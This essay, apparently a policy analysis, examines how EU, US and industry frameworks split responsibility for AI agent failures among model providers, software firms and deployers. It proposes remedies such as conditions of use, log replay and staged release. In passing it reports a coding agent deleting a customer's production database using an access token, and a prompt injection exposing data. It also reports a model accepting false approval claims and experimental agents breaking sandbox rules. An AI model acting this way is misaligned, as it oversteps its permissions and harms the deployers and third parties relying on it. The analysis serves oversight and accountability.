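Suppose the model behind the recruitment agent marks down people who have taken a career break, so that the agent shortlists 5% of them and 20% of everyone else. An employer with five such applicants will probably find none of them on its shortlist. But that would still happen about a third of the time if the agent treated them like everyone else, so the employer has little reason to suspect anything. The software firm has 200 customers, each with five such applicants. If it could see all their results, it would find about 50 people with career breaks on the shortlists, rather than the 200 or so expected if the agent treated everyone alike.

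The software firm would then have to deal with the fault in its own product. But none of the articles in the table requires it to tell the model provider, whose model may be inside a dozen other recruitment agents. "The provider" that employers must inform under the Act is the provider of the high-risk system. These reports reach the model provider only if it also built the agent, or if a contract requires someone to pass them on.

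The EU's voluntary Code of Practice fills part of this gap for the most capable models. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, a provider that follows the Code must evaluate its model inside larger systems with tools or a harness, and consider how the model's capabilities are likely to appear in deployment. It must also consider sources of risk such as the model learning during use, failing to coordinate with other AI systems, or colluding with them. After release, it must keep monitoring the model and draw on incident reports and user feedback. If a risk becomes unacceptable, the provider must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

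Under the Code, the model provider should look for facts about deployment, but the Code can't require the provider's customers to supply them. A customer with a zero-retention agreement can follow every rule in the table and still leave the provider with almost nothing to examine.

The Code's safety rules also cover only systemic risks. Apart from the four dangers that providers must always assess, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Biased shortlists could spread at scale if many employers used the same model, but they would probably not meet the first condition, because much older models can also rank CVs unfairly. A mistaken refund would not meet it either.

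Tools do affect which models fall under these rules. Nannini and colleagues explain that a model counts as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, or if the European Commission designates it. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is designated. The Commission considers the Act's existing definitions sufficient to cover agents, but describes its thinking about how to regulate them as "only preliminary".

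Under Article 53 of the Act, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, which is weaker than a presumption that it complies. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, states that such codes create no presumption of compliance, although Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code does create one.

### An employer that repurposes a general agent

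An employer could connect a general office agent to a folder of job applications and ask it to rank them, instead of buying a recruitment agent. The employer would then become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, because it had changed the purpose of a system that was not high-risk.

The company that originally supplied the agent would stop being its provider for this use, but it would have to help. Under Article 25(2), as amended in July 2026, this help includes, where relevant, providing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing and validation. Annex XII does not cover failure modes, so the employer that repurposes a finished agent has a clearer legal right to be told about them than the software firm that builds on the bare model. The software firm depends more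 on what it can negotiate.

The original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. That exception is fair to a company that built an agent to sort email and never tested it on CVs. But it doesn't prevent an employer from using the agent on CVs anyway, without documentation or test access, in a setting the original provider has not assessed.

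The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification give the provider another reason to exclude high-risk uses. Gardhouse and colleagues summarise the draft, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer in the terms is not enough if those materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

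A thorough exclusion would therefore keep the office agent out of the high-risk category and free its provider from helping customers who ignore the limit. A half-hearted exclusion, such as a disclaimer from a company whose advertisements show its agent sorting CVs, would not keep the agent out of that category under the draft guidelines. It's less clear whether it would end the duty to help, since Article 25(2) has its own wording. The guidelines were still a draft when Gardhouse and colleagues wrote about them in the summer of 2026, so companies can't yet treat these tests as settled.

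### Why most of these duties have not started

The amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It moved the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council said the main reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

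The postponement covers the rules on classification, the design of high-risk systems and the duties of the companies involved, including the written agreements with suppliers and the duty to help a new provider. It does not cover Article 53 or Article 72. Article 72, on monitoring, applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little effect until the classification rules start. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which leaves the software firm three months to use it.

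If the software firm lawfully starts selling its recruitment agent before 2 December 2027, the agent will stay outside the high-risk rules after that date unless its design changes significantly. If replacing the language model counts as a significant change, firms would have a reason to keep an old model even when a newer one makes fewer mistakes.

### Does the Act regulate the wrong thing?

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the Act for regulating models and systems when an agent's risks also depend on its environment, tools and permissions. The Act's heaviest duties depend on a system's intended use, or on a model's capabilities and the computing power used to train it. An agent can become much more dangerous without any of these changing. If the shop raised its refund agent's limit from £100 to £100,000, the agent would still be a customer-service agent, and the high-risk rules would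 impose no new duties on anyone.

This criticism is right about permissions, but the Act does take some account of context. In its risk assessment, the software firm has to consider foreseeable misuse, the knowledge it can expect of employers, and the "presumable context" in which they will use the agent. It also has to test the agent before selling it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the firm's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The firm can do this for the connections it ships, but not for a database that an employer connects two years later, unless the employer tells the firm about it.

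The Act's high-risk assessments concern health, safety and fundamental rights, so the law mostly doesn't protect a shop that loses money through its own agent. I think this is reasonable when the shop bears the loss. It is harder to defend when other people do, as happened to the car rental firms whose bookings disappeared along with PocketOS's database.

Gardhouse and colleagues also return to the problem of many hands. The Act assigns duties to each role, on the assumption that companies further down the chain can manage risks using what companies further up tell them. This assumption fails if the information is late or too general, or if the software firm has no technical means to monitor or override the agent. Companies that supply tools are usually neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, which relies on contracts to bring them in.

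A contract under Article 25 would have done little in the PocketOS case. The article links a tool supplier to the provider of a high-risk system, and a coding agent is not normally high-risk, so it would not have applied. Even if it had, the contract would have been with Cursor, the software firm, but the company that needed to know what the access token could do was PocketOS, Railway's customer.

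Supervision is also divided. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and most systems that a model provider, or a company in the same group, builds on the provider's model. When an independent software firm builds the agent, a national authority normally supervises the agent while the AI Office supervises the model. A regulator can therefore see both the model and the agent most easily when the same company or group builds them, which is also when information about them is least divided.

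Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report under the Act. This could show that two recruitment agents share the career-break fault, but someone would have to analyse the reports. The AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units with many other tasks.

### The case for dividing the duties

Good arguments still support the basic division. Some problems, such as a model's tendency to reproduce sensitive training data, take less work to fix once in the model than separately in every product. But employers and software firms know more about hiring than model providers do. Teichmann, in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, likewise distinguishes between model providers, companies that adapt or integrate models, and deployers, and uses four principles to allocate obligations among them.

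Making the model provider responsible for everything its customers do would require it to know each employer's hiring rules and each applicant's history, but privacy, secrecy and cost already limit monitoring. It would also give the employer less reason to check its own records, which no other company can correct.

Much of the debate goes back to *Ahead of the Curve*, a June 2025 report by Oueslati and Staes-Polet for The Future Society, a policy organisation. Gardhouse and colleagues, who include Oueslati, build on its account of how the Act applies to agents. They accept that responsibility must be shared along the whole chain, with model providers addressing what they can best address and others refining the assessment in deployment. They mainly question whether the Act gives each company the means to do its part.

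Nannini and colleagues quote the Future Society's report, which concludes that the technical standards under development "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". They are somewhat more hopeful themselves, because the draft risk-management standard requires companies to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness. But most of the standards were still unpublished working drafts in early 2026, so neither view had been tested.

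Dividing the duties seems right to me. The more serious problem seems to be the lack of a way for reports of faults to reach the model provider. The Act could leave every company's responsibilities as they are and still require the software firm to tell the model provider when it traces a fault to the model. That would be far less intrusive than giving the model provider the employer's logs.

### What a contract can shift

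Outside the high-risk rules, contracts do much to determine who pays when an agent fails. Suppose the software firm's terms make the shop solely responsible for everything the refund agent does. That makes sense for the refund limit, which the shop chose and can quickly lower. It makes less sense if the agent issues a refund because a customer falsely claimed a manager's approval, and the model provider's tests had already shown that the model tends to accept such claims. Anthropic published a finding of this kind about Mythos 5.1, so a careful shop could have allowed for it, but the shop would have had to find it in a system card of more than 200 pages.

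Applied to PocketOS, the same clause would place the whole loss on the company that didn't know what its token could do. PocketOS would have a strong reason to search its files for old tokens, but Railway would have no reason to make its tokens safer beyond wanting to keep its customers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that US software providers have sometimes made users responsible for managing risk, and that this can undermine risk management when users lack practical control.

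A contract also can't bind people who never signed it. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), published by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes an airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misdescribed its policy on bereavement fares. A deployer in that position can try to recover the money from its supplier, but a sole-responsibility clause would normally prevent recovery.

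Contracts could provide the missing channel for software firms to report model faults to the model provider. The written agreement that Article 25 requires is meant to help the software firm comply, but the parties can also add a reporting clause. A small software firm is unlikely to get unusual terms from one of the three companies whose models most agents use, but it might get this clause fairly easily because the model provider would benefit from it.

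The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers of tools and components. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that such terms will be enough to produce the technical cooperation agents need. The terms would at least spare a small firm from working out which questions to ask about a calendar connector.

### CoSAI and the cloud companies' schemes

Cloud companies have long published "shared responsibility" schemes that state which security tasks belong to them and which to the customer. CoSAI's May 2026 framework extends this idea to AI. It divides a system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Its central rule is that every component should have exactly one accountable party.

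In CoSAI's main example, a prompt injection gets past a customer-service chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for keeping customers' systems isolated from one another, and the application developer is accountable for the controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation using the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could access, and preparing for incidents.

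This approach fits what each company knows and controls much better than a clause that blames the customer for everything. It is also more useful after a failure, because it focuses on which controls failed and who has to repair each one. Several companies may have repairs to make after one incident.

The framework works less well for PocketOS. CoSAI makes the organisation using a system accountable for managing identities and access, and makes the cloud or platform provider responsible for carrying out part of the work. PocketOS would therefore be accountable for the token. It controlled where the token was stored, but only Railway knew what the token could do. CoSAI also asks platform providers to supply robust tools for managing access. That requirement might apply to Railway's unrestricted tokens, but a hosting company could argue that its tokens met it.

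CoSAI also has trouble keeping to one accountable party as agents become more autonomous. It grades autonomy from 0 to 5, drawing on the engineering scale for self-driving cars and on adaptations of it, including one by the Cloud Security Alliance.

| Level of autonomy | Who is mainly accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0–1: a person starts each action | The user or the organisation |
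| 2–3: a person approves plans or actively supervises | The application developer |
| 4–5: a person handles exceptions or reviews afterwards | The application developer and the company supplying the agent platform, jointly |

At the two highest levels, two companies share accountability for the same behaviour, which the central rule was meant to avoid. The refund agent would be at level 4 if it paid small refunds by itself and referred large ones to staff. The shop would still be accountable for the limits of the agent's autonomy and for deciding when staff step in. This is sensible because the shop knows what a mistake costs.

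Microsoft's scheme for its Azure cloud is an older example of the approach. CoSAI built its five-layer model on existing three-layer models, which cover usage, application and platform, and explains how Azure customers can map their current assignments of responsibility onto the five layers. CoSAI says the three-layer models don't address the boundaries of agents or the governance of training data, and leave accountability for regulatory compliance ambiguous, but its comparison isn't neutral because it was promoting a replacement. It also notes that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had published no shared-responsibility model for AI by May 2026.

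A shop that rents its model and agent through Azure could use either scheme to find out who should fix a fault, but the model provider would not learn from either one what the shop's agent is allowed to do. CoSAI gives the model provider four main tasks: designing and training the model securely, validating it, documenting it, and disclosing its versions and vulnerabilities. All the information in these tasks flows from the model provider to its customers. Users are supposed to report anomalies, but CoSAI does not list passing those reports to the model provider among the application developer's responsibilities.

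CoSAI does ask for records that would make such reports useful, including details of an agent's tool calls, times when a person overrode it, and attempts to cross its boundaries. The framework is voluntary, so none of this is an obligation until a company adopts it or writes it into a contract.

### American laws and proposals

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on large AI developers instead of classifying each agent by its intended use, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain. A model provider can't escape these duties by arguing that it never meant its model for recruitment. But the laws may not cover a small company that builds or runs a highly capable agent, even if that company decides what the agent can access.

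The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place more responsibility on model providers by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Under the liability rule, the car rental firms might have had a claim against Anthropic for their deleted bookings, even though Anthropic did not know about PocketOS's token.

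Liability of this kind would give a model provider a strong reason to learn what its customers let their agents do, or to refuse customers who won't say. It would also give the provider a stronger reason to train models not to use other people's tokens, which only the provider can do. But if the provider couldn't recover part of the cost from a careless deployer or tool supplier, those companies would have less reason to limit their agents' permissions, and the provider's own evaluators could not check them.

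## Ways to connect provider and deployer assessments

A liability rule may give a model provider a reason to learn what its customers let their agents do, but the companies still have to decide which facts to exchange and who will collect the rest. The main proposals supply different facts:

| Remedy | Missing knowledge it supplies | Who must act | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | What the provider's tests assumed | Model provider, then each deployer | Checking every deployment against them |
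| Testing before launch | How the agent copes with this deployer's records and rules | Deployer or system provider | Test cases, and staff to judge the results |
| Replaying logs | What a planned change to the agent would do | Whoever runs the harness | Saved copies of the agent's work, and new runs |
| Information-flow modelling | How people and software together reach a decision | An assessor with access to both companies | Interviews and analysis |
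| Staged release | What real users do | Deployer | A slower launch and some real mistakes |
| Shared incident reports | What has gone wrong elsewhere | Every company in the chain | Staff time and legal exposure |

### Conditions of use

Conditions of use are the stated circumstances in which a provider intends its assessment to hold. If a provider has tested refunds of up to £100 and says so, a shop that allows refunds of £500 knows the test doesn't cover them. Like any disclosure, stating these conditions helps only with facts that somebody already knows.

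*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes that a safety case should state what is inside the system it covers, what belongs to the environment, what is out of scope, and how the system may change while the safety claim remains valid. Its example company, RobotCorp, uses a Gemini 2.5 coding agent that it has configured itself. RobotCorp vouches for the configured agent but not for the model, so it depends on what the supplier discloses about the model, which isn't always much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one provider half marks for explaining its assumptions, because the provider's framework acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but didn't spell them out.

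A provider could write many of its conditions once for all customers. According to *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), two products built on the same model can share security assumptions about how the supplier made it, though the consequences of a wrong assumption differ between products. Checking that an earlier justification still holds is also easier than repeating the analysis.

### Car parts designed before the car

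A company that makes chips for cars often doesn't know which car a chip will go into. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, lets the company develop the chip as a "safety element out of context", using assumptions about the car.

The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, explains how this works for software. The supplier assumes a set of safety requirements, gathers evidence that the part meets them, and lists the requirements in a safety manual along with the "assumptions of use" that the buyer must satisfy. The buyer must check that the assumed requirements match those of its vehicle and that the assumptions of use hold there. If either check fails, the part is unsuitable or the buyer must add safety measures.

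Some promises about a component can hold in every system that uses it, while others hold only in certain set-ups. *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* (Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues) separates these two kinds of promise for software that moves a lifting arm to a preset position in two different construction machines. Similarly, a provider might promise that the refund agent's model never requests a tool the harness hasn't offered, in any deployment, but promise a 0.1% error rate only where the order lookup reports every matching customer.

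ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) also requires companies to validate their assumptions about human behaviour, including how people will respond to a hazard. By the same logic, a provider that assumes "staff check every refund above £100" would need somebody to find out whether the staff actually read the requests.

This approach takes work, and ZVEI warns that buyers can easily overlook the effort of integration. Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context* says that many component makers were highly critical at first but most have since adapted, though they have to produce a lot of documentation. These sources show that an industry can work this way, but they don't measure how many accidents it prevents.

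### Chemicals and their safe uses

REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, addresses the problem that suppliers can't foresee everything their customers will do. For example, a factory might buy a solvent for wiping parts in a ventilated room and later want to spray it. Suppliers describe safe conditions for known uses in "exposure scenarios", which they can attach to a product's safety data sheet.

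Under *Downstream Users* (2011), the part of REACH on customers' duties, the factory has a right to tell its supplier in writing about the new use. For a registered substance, the supplier must then assess the use before its next delivery or within a month, whichever is later. If it cannot support the use for health or environmental reasons, it must give those reasons in writing to the factory and the EU's chemicals agency. Distributors must pass such requests up the supply chain.

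The factory can also assess the use itself. It must normally do so, and report to the agency, if it works outside the supplier's conditions or the supplier advises against the use. It does not need to do its own assessment if its precautions are at least as strict as the supplier's.

Article 34 of REACH (*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*, 2006) also requires companies to tell their suppliers about newly discovered hazards and about evidence that the recommended precautions may be inadequate. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent duty to report a fault to the model provider.

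REACH would suit the refund agent in some ways. A shop that wanted to raise its limit to £500 could ask the software firm to cover the higher limit in its assessment, and the firm could test it or pass the request to the model provider. If the shop preferred to keep its rules secret from both, it could run its own assessment.

### Where the comparisons fail

A model provider may replace its model within months, and a deployer would then need to recheck any assessment it made of the old one. A solvent's properties, by contrast, stay the same from year to year.

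ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions and, according to ISO, does not address a system's normal performance. If an agent pays a customer who lied convincingly, it has not malfunctioned. The model has made a poor judgement, or a reasonable one based on false information. Much of what goes wrong with agents would therefore be outside the standard's scope.

Ordinary software is also easier to specify. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that models for common classification tasks typically get between one in ten and one in a thousand cases wrong, even after many measures to reduce errors. Such models can hardly meet the failure rates in safety standards. The paper also reports that it is hard to identify all the assumptions an AI system makes about its context, which is still true even though today's models are far better.

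Unneeded functions are also a problem. A carmaker that uses only part of a software component can remove the rest or make sure that nothing calls it. A shop that deploys an AI agent can't remove the model's ability to write a persuasive email or plan a theft, so it can only withhold the tools the agent would need to act on those abilities.

Carmakers employ safety engineers, but many shops have no engineer, so a long safety manual that works for a carmaker would probably go unread at a shop.

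### A statement for the refund agent

A short statement of conditions might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Covers | This version of the model, for refunds on single orders, in English |
| Result | 10 wrong refunds in 10,000 simulated requests (0.1%; the true rate in this test is probably between 0.05% and 0.18%) |
| Holds only if | The system prompt states the shop's refund rules. The order lookup reports every matching order. The agent's account cannot refund more than £100, or more than the customer paid. |
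| Not tested | Requests from other companies' agents; photographs as proof of damage; conversations of more than 20 messages |
| Test again if | The model, the order lookup or the refund limit changes |
| Tell the provider if | Staff find more than 3 wrong refunds in a batch of 1,000 that they check |

The shop can check the refund limit in a few minutes, and the payment company can enforce it automatically. The shop would have to ask the software firm whether the lookup reports every match. At the tested rate, chance alone would produce more than 3 wrong refunds in about one batch in 50, so a report would usually mean something had changed.

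The 0.18% error rate in the statement depends on what share of the simulated customers lied. The provider could publish that share, but the shop couldn't compare it with its own because it doesn't know how many of its customers lie. The shop's error rate could therefore be well above 0.18% even if it met every condition in the statement.

There is no direct evidence yet that statements like this reduce agents' failures. The easiest test would be for a software firm to give the statements to half of its new customers and compare how the two groups set up their agents.

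### Estimating a change from logs

Suppose the shop wants its harness to refuse any refund above £100 and let the agent try something else. The shop's logs show how many refunds would have hit the limit, but not whether the agent would then have asked a member of staff or split a £150 refund into two of £75, because the harness has never refused the agent a refund.

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for testing a new rule on logged sessions. It replays each session up to the point where the rule would have changed something. If that never happens, the old result still applies. If the rule would have ended the session, the deployer counts it in the way they chose in advance. If the agent would have carried on, someone restores a saved copy of its working environment from that moment and runs the agent again.

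The researchers tested this with a coding agent in a sandbox. A second model scored the risk of each command, and a "gate" refused commands above a certain score but let the agent retry. They recorded 7,200 sessions without a gate, used them to predict the effect of two gates, and then ran both gates live. They counted breaking the sandbox's rules as harm. They decided beforehand to approve a gate only if they could be 95% confident that the harm rate was at most 25% and, separately, 95% confident that the agent succeeded in at least 37% of sessions.

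| | Looser gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which it first refuses a command | 14% | 41% |
| Harm, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm, after rerunning those sessions | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision from reruns and from live runs | Reject | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to make either decision. The simple shortcut of treating every refusal as the end of the session would have put the looser gate's harm at 24.45%, and anyone who accepted that figure would have wrongly approved the gate.

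The reruns needed about half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably, not counting the calls needed to create the log. If the researchers had created the log just for this purpose, the live test would have needed only about 47% as many calls as the log and reruns combined. Most deployers have logs of some kind, but fewer will have saved the state of the agent's environment before each risky step. In this experiment, these saved states averaged 61 megabytes per session, or about 1.2 terabytes for 20,000 sessions.

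Logs that record the step at which each harm occurred can also support a tighter upper limit on harm. In a 300-session test of a gate that simply stops the agent, the researchers could certify that harm was at most 6.4% when the log included this detail. Without it, they could certify only that harm was at most 15.9%, because they couldn't tell whether the gate would have stopped the agent in time.

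The method helps much less when the model changes. Given the same inputs, the old model reproduced all 99 logged sessions, and a new model reproduced none. Any difference in actions counted as a failure to reproduce the session, so this result doesn't show that the new model was worse. But a deployer could not use the old logs to predict the new model's harm, and has to run a new model to learn how it will behave.

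Another experiment tested two agents working in sequence, as the shop's and the courier's do. The second agent broke the rules in 17.8% of runs when it started in a clean workspace, but in 11.5% when it took over the first agent's workspace. Both agents broke the rules in 8.5% of the joint runs, more than four times the 2% expected from multiplying their separate rates.

All the agents used models of 14 or 27 billion parameters from a single family, much smaller than the leading models, and none tried to evade oversight. Live harm was higher than predicted in all four comparisons of gates that allow retries, by at most 0.8 percentage points. The method also needs an environment that someone can restore. A software firm could restore a test copy of the order system, but it could not undo a real customer's bad experience.

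### A recruitment tool seen from both sides

Some facts emerge only when somebody examines the supplier's product together with the customer's way of working. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes such an assessment for a municipality that was considering an AI recruitment tool. The assessors drew a diagram of each side, showing what information was available at each step, who or what transformed it, and where it went next. For the supplier's side, they used documents, a demonstration and four interviews, two of them with municipal employees who had encountered the tool as job candidates elsewhere. For the municipality's side, they interviewed ten people.

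The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores each answer separately and ranks the candidates. The supplier's tests had found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity in its most-used scoring models. But the diagram showed that human assessors sometimes did the scoring instead. They read the whole interview, so they could pick up cues that weren't available to the software, and recruiters couldn't tell which scores came from people. The supplier's risk assessment concentrated on the accuracy and fairness of its models and didn't fully address the human scorers or the danger that busy recruiters would simply accept the ranking, which they couldn't edit.

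The assessors then combined the two diagrams in three ways:

| Use of the tool | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| It filters candidates before the usual video interviews | Recruiters keep control, but the municipality may gain little |
| Recruiters see its scores beside their own | More information, but no rule for resolving disagreements |
| It replaces the video interviews and draws up the shortlist | The tool's biases can fully affect the outcome |

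The same tool with the same test results would therefore carry different risks depending on a choice only the municipality could make. Three months later, the municipality had added checkpoints and documentation routines to its hiring process. Its staff called the work demanding but constructive.

This is one case, and nobody measured whether hiring became fairer. Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that the work was for, which was paid for the assessment but not for the research. The findings about the human scorers are still persuasive because they concern how the tool worked, not how well the method performed. Both organisations cooperated openly, which a small customer can't expect from a large supplier. The assessment stopped at the company that sold the tool, so it would not by itself have given any information to the provider of an underlying model.

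### Testing before launch and releasing in stages

A shop could test its refund agent on 500 old requests, using a payment tool that only writes to a log, and compare the agent's decisions with those of staff. Checking the results would take about 17 hours at two minutes per case. The test would include the shop's real duplicates, exceptions and badly written order notes, which no provider has.

*Safe for Whom?* compares safety scores given with and without knowledge of the user's circumstances. The shop could similarly have staff judge each refund from the conversation alone, then again with the order record open. Cases where the two judgements differ would show what a provider that sees only the conversation is likely to miss.

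An agent that makes no errors on 500 cases could still have an error rate of up to about 0.6% (at 95% confidence). Old requests also come from customers who were writing to a person, and people may try different stories when they write to a machine.

Staged release can reveal some of this while limiting the money lost to mistakes. The agent might begin by drafting refunds for staff to approve, then pay small ones for 1% of customers, and then gradually take on more. Early stages are more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones. With 20,000 refunds a month, a 1% stage covers about 200. An agent that gets 5% of them wrong would make about ten mistakes, which staff would probably notice. An agent that gets 0.1% wrong would have only an 18% chance of making any mistake that month.

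Staged live trials may also miss attacks, because attackers have little reason to study an agent that handles 200 small refunds. The shop should keep its refund limit after the last stage, because the agent then becomes a more attractive target. Zhao and colleagues also object that a live trial exposes users to the risk being assessed. That is acceptable when the risk is a delayed £40 refund, but much less so when the agent can delete customers' bookings.

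### Sharing incident reports

A deployer that discovers a new way to trick its agent can warn other deployers before they encounter it. To be useful to a model provider, a report should include the model version, the tools and permissions involved, what the agent did, and which safeguard failed or worked. It should also include roughly how many sessions the agent had run, so that the provider can estimate a rate.

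The evidence for incident reporting as a remedy is mostly indirect. Replit and Railway both changed their products soon after customers publicised a deletion, so reports can lead to fixes, but those customers had to embarrass their suppliers publicly. A private report from a little-known company might have achieved less. A neutral body that removed names and pooled the reports could ease companies' fear of legal trouble, though it would need funding.

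### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Another proposal is to let outside evaluators work inside AI laboratories with access similar to an employee's. They could read unpublished test results, question staff and check whether a provider's stated conditions match the tests it ran. This would make the information that providers give deployers more trustworthy.

However, an evaluator working inside a lab sees only the information the lab receives. This excludes conversations under zero-retention agreements, traffic in Amazon's cloud, and facts such as what PocketOS's token could do.

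Evaluators could supply facts about deployment if some of them also worked with deployers. The assessors of the recruitment tool found the problem with human scoring by studying the supplier's product closely, and they could judge how much the problem mattered because they also knew how the municipality hired. A provider could arrange similar access to a sample of willing customers, though these customers would probably run their agents more carefully than most.

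### Small deployers, safer defaults and test kits

Many deployers have neither the skill nor the money for most of this. A shop with five employees will not build a log-replay system or commission ten interviews. But the Hong Kong experiment suggests that such a shop can still get some protection. In that experiment, Voroshilov used four controls that required no security engineering and roughly halved the agent's running cost.

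Under REACH, a company that uses less than a tonne of a substance a year does not have to write a full safety report, but it must still consider its use of the substance, take suitable precautions and tell the agency that it is relying on the exemption. A similar rule for agents should depend on what the agent can do rather than the firm's size, because a small firm's agent can harm many others, as PocketOS's did.

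Providers could instead ship safer defaults that protect customers without requiring them to assess anything. This is probably the best remedy for mistakes that nearly every deployer wants to avoid. Replit's separate databases and Railway's 48-hour delay both protect customers who are unaware of the danger, but a model provider could not have introduced either.

Defaults can't supply a rule that only the deployer knows, such as who counts as an eligible client. People also switch defaults off when they get in the way, as users did when they gave Codex full access. A default that sends every refund request to staff would save the shop little work and might lead them to approve requests without reading them.

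Test kits could cover some of what defaults miss. A software firm might supply 200 scripted refund requests with blanks for the shop's time limit and maximum refund. The requests would include two customers with the same name, a false claim that a manager has approved, and an instruction hidden in an order note. Similarly, companies that sell development tools in the car industry can give customers test cases and test suites, according to ZVEI, though the customer remains responsible for using the tool suitably. Trade associations could share the work. Industry bodies for users of chemicals agreed on a common format for safety information about mixtures, according to ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency.

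A kit could also send results back to the model provider. If 1,000 shops returned only their settings and the number of cases their agents got wrong, the provider could see which settings lead to errors without reading any customer's messages. The figures would probably understate how often agents make mistakes, because shops that run the tests are likely to be more careful than those that don't.
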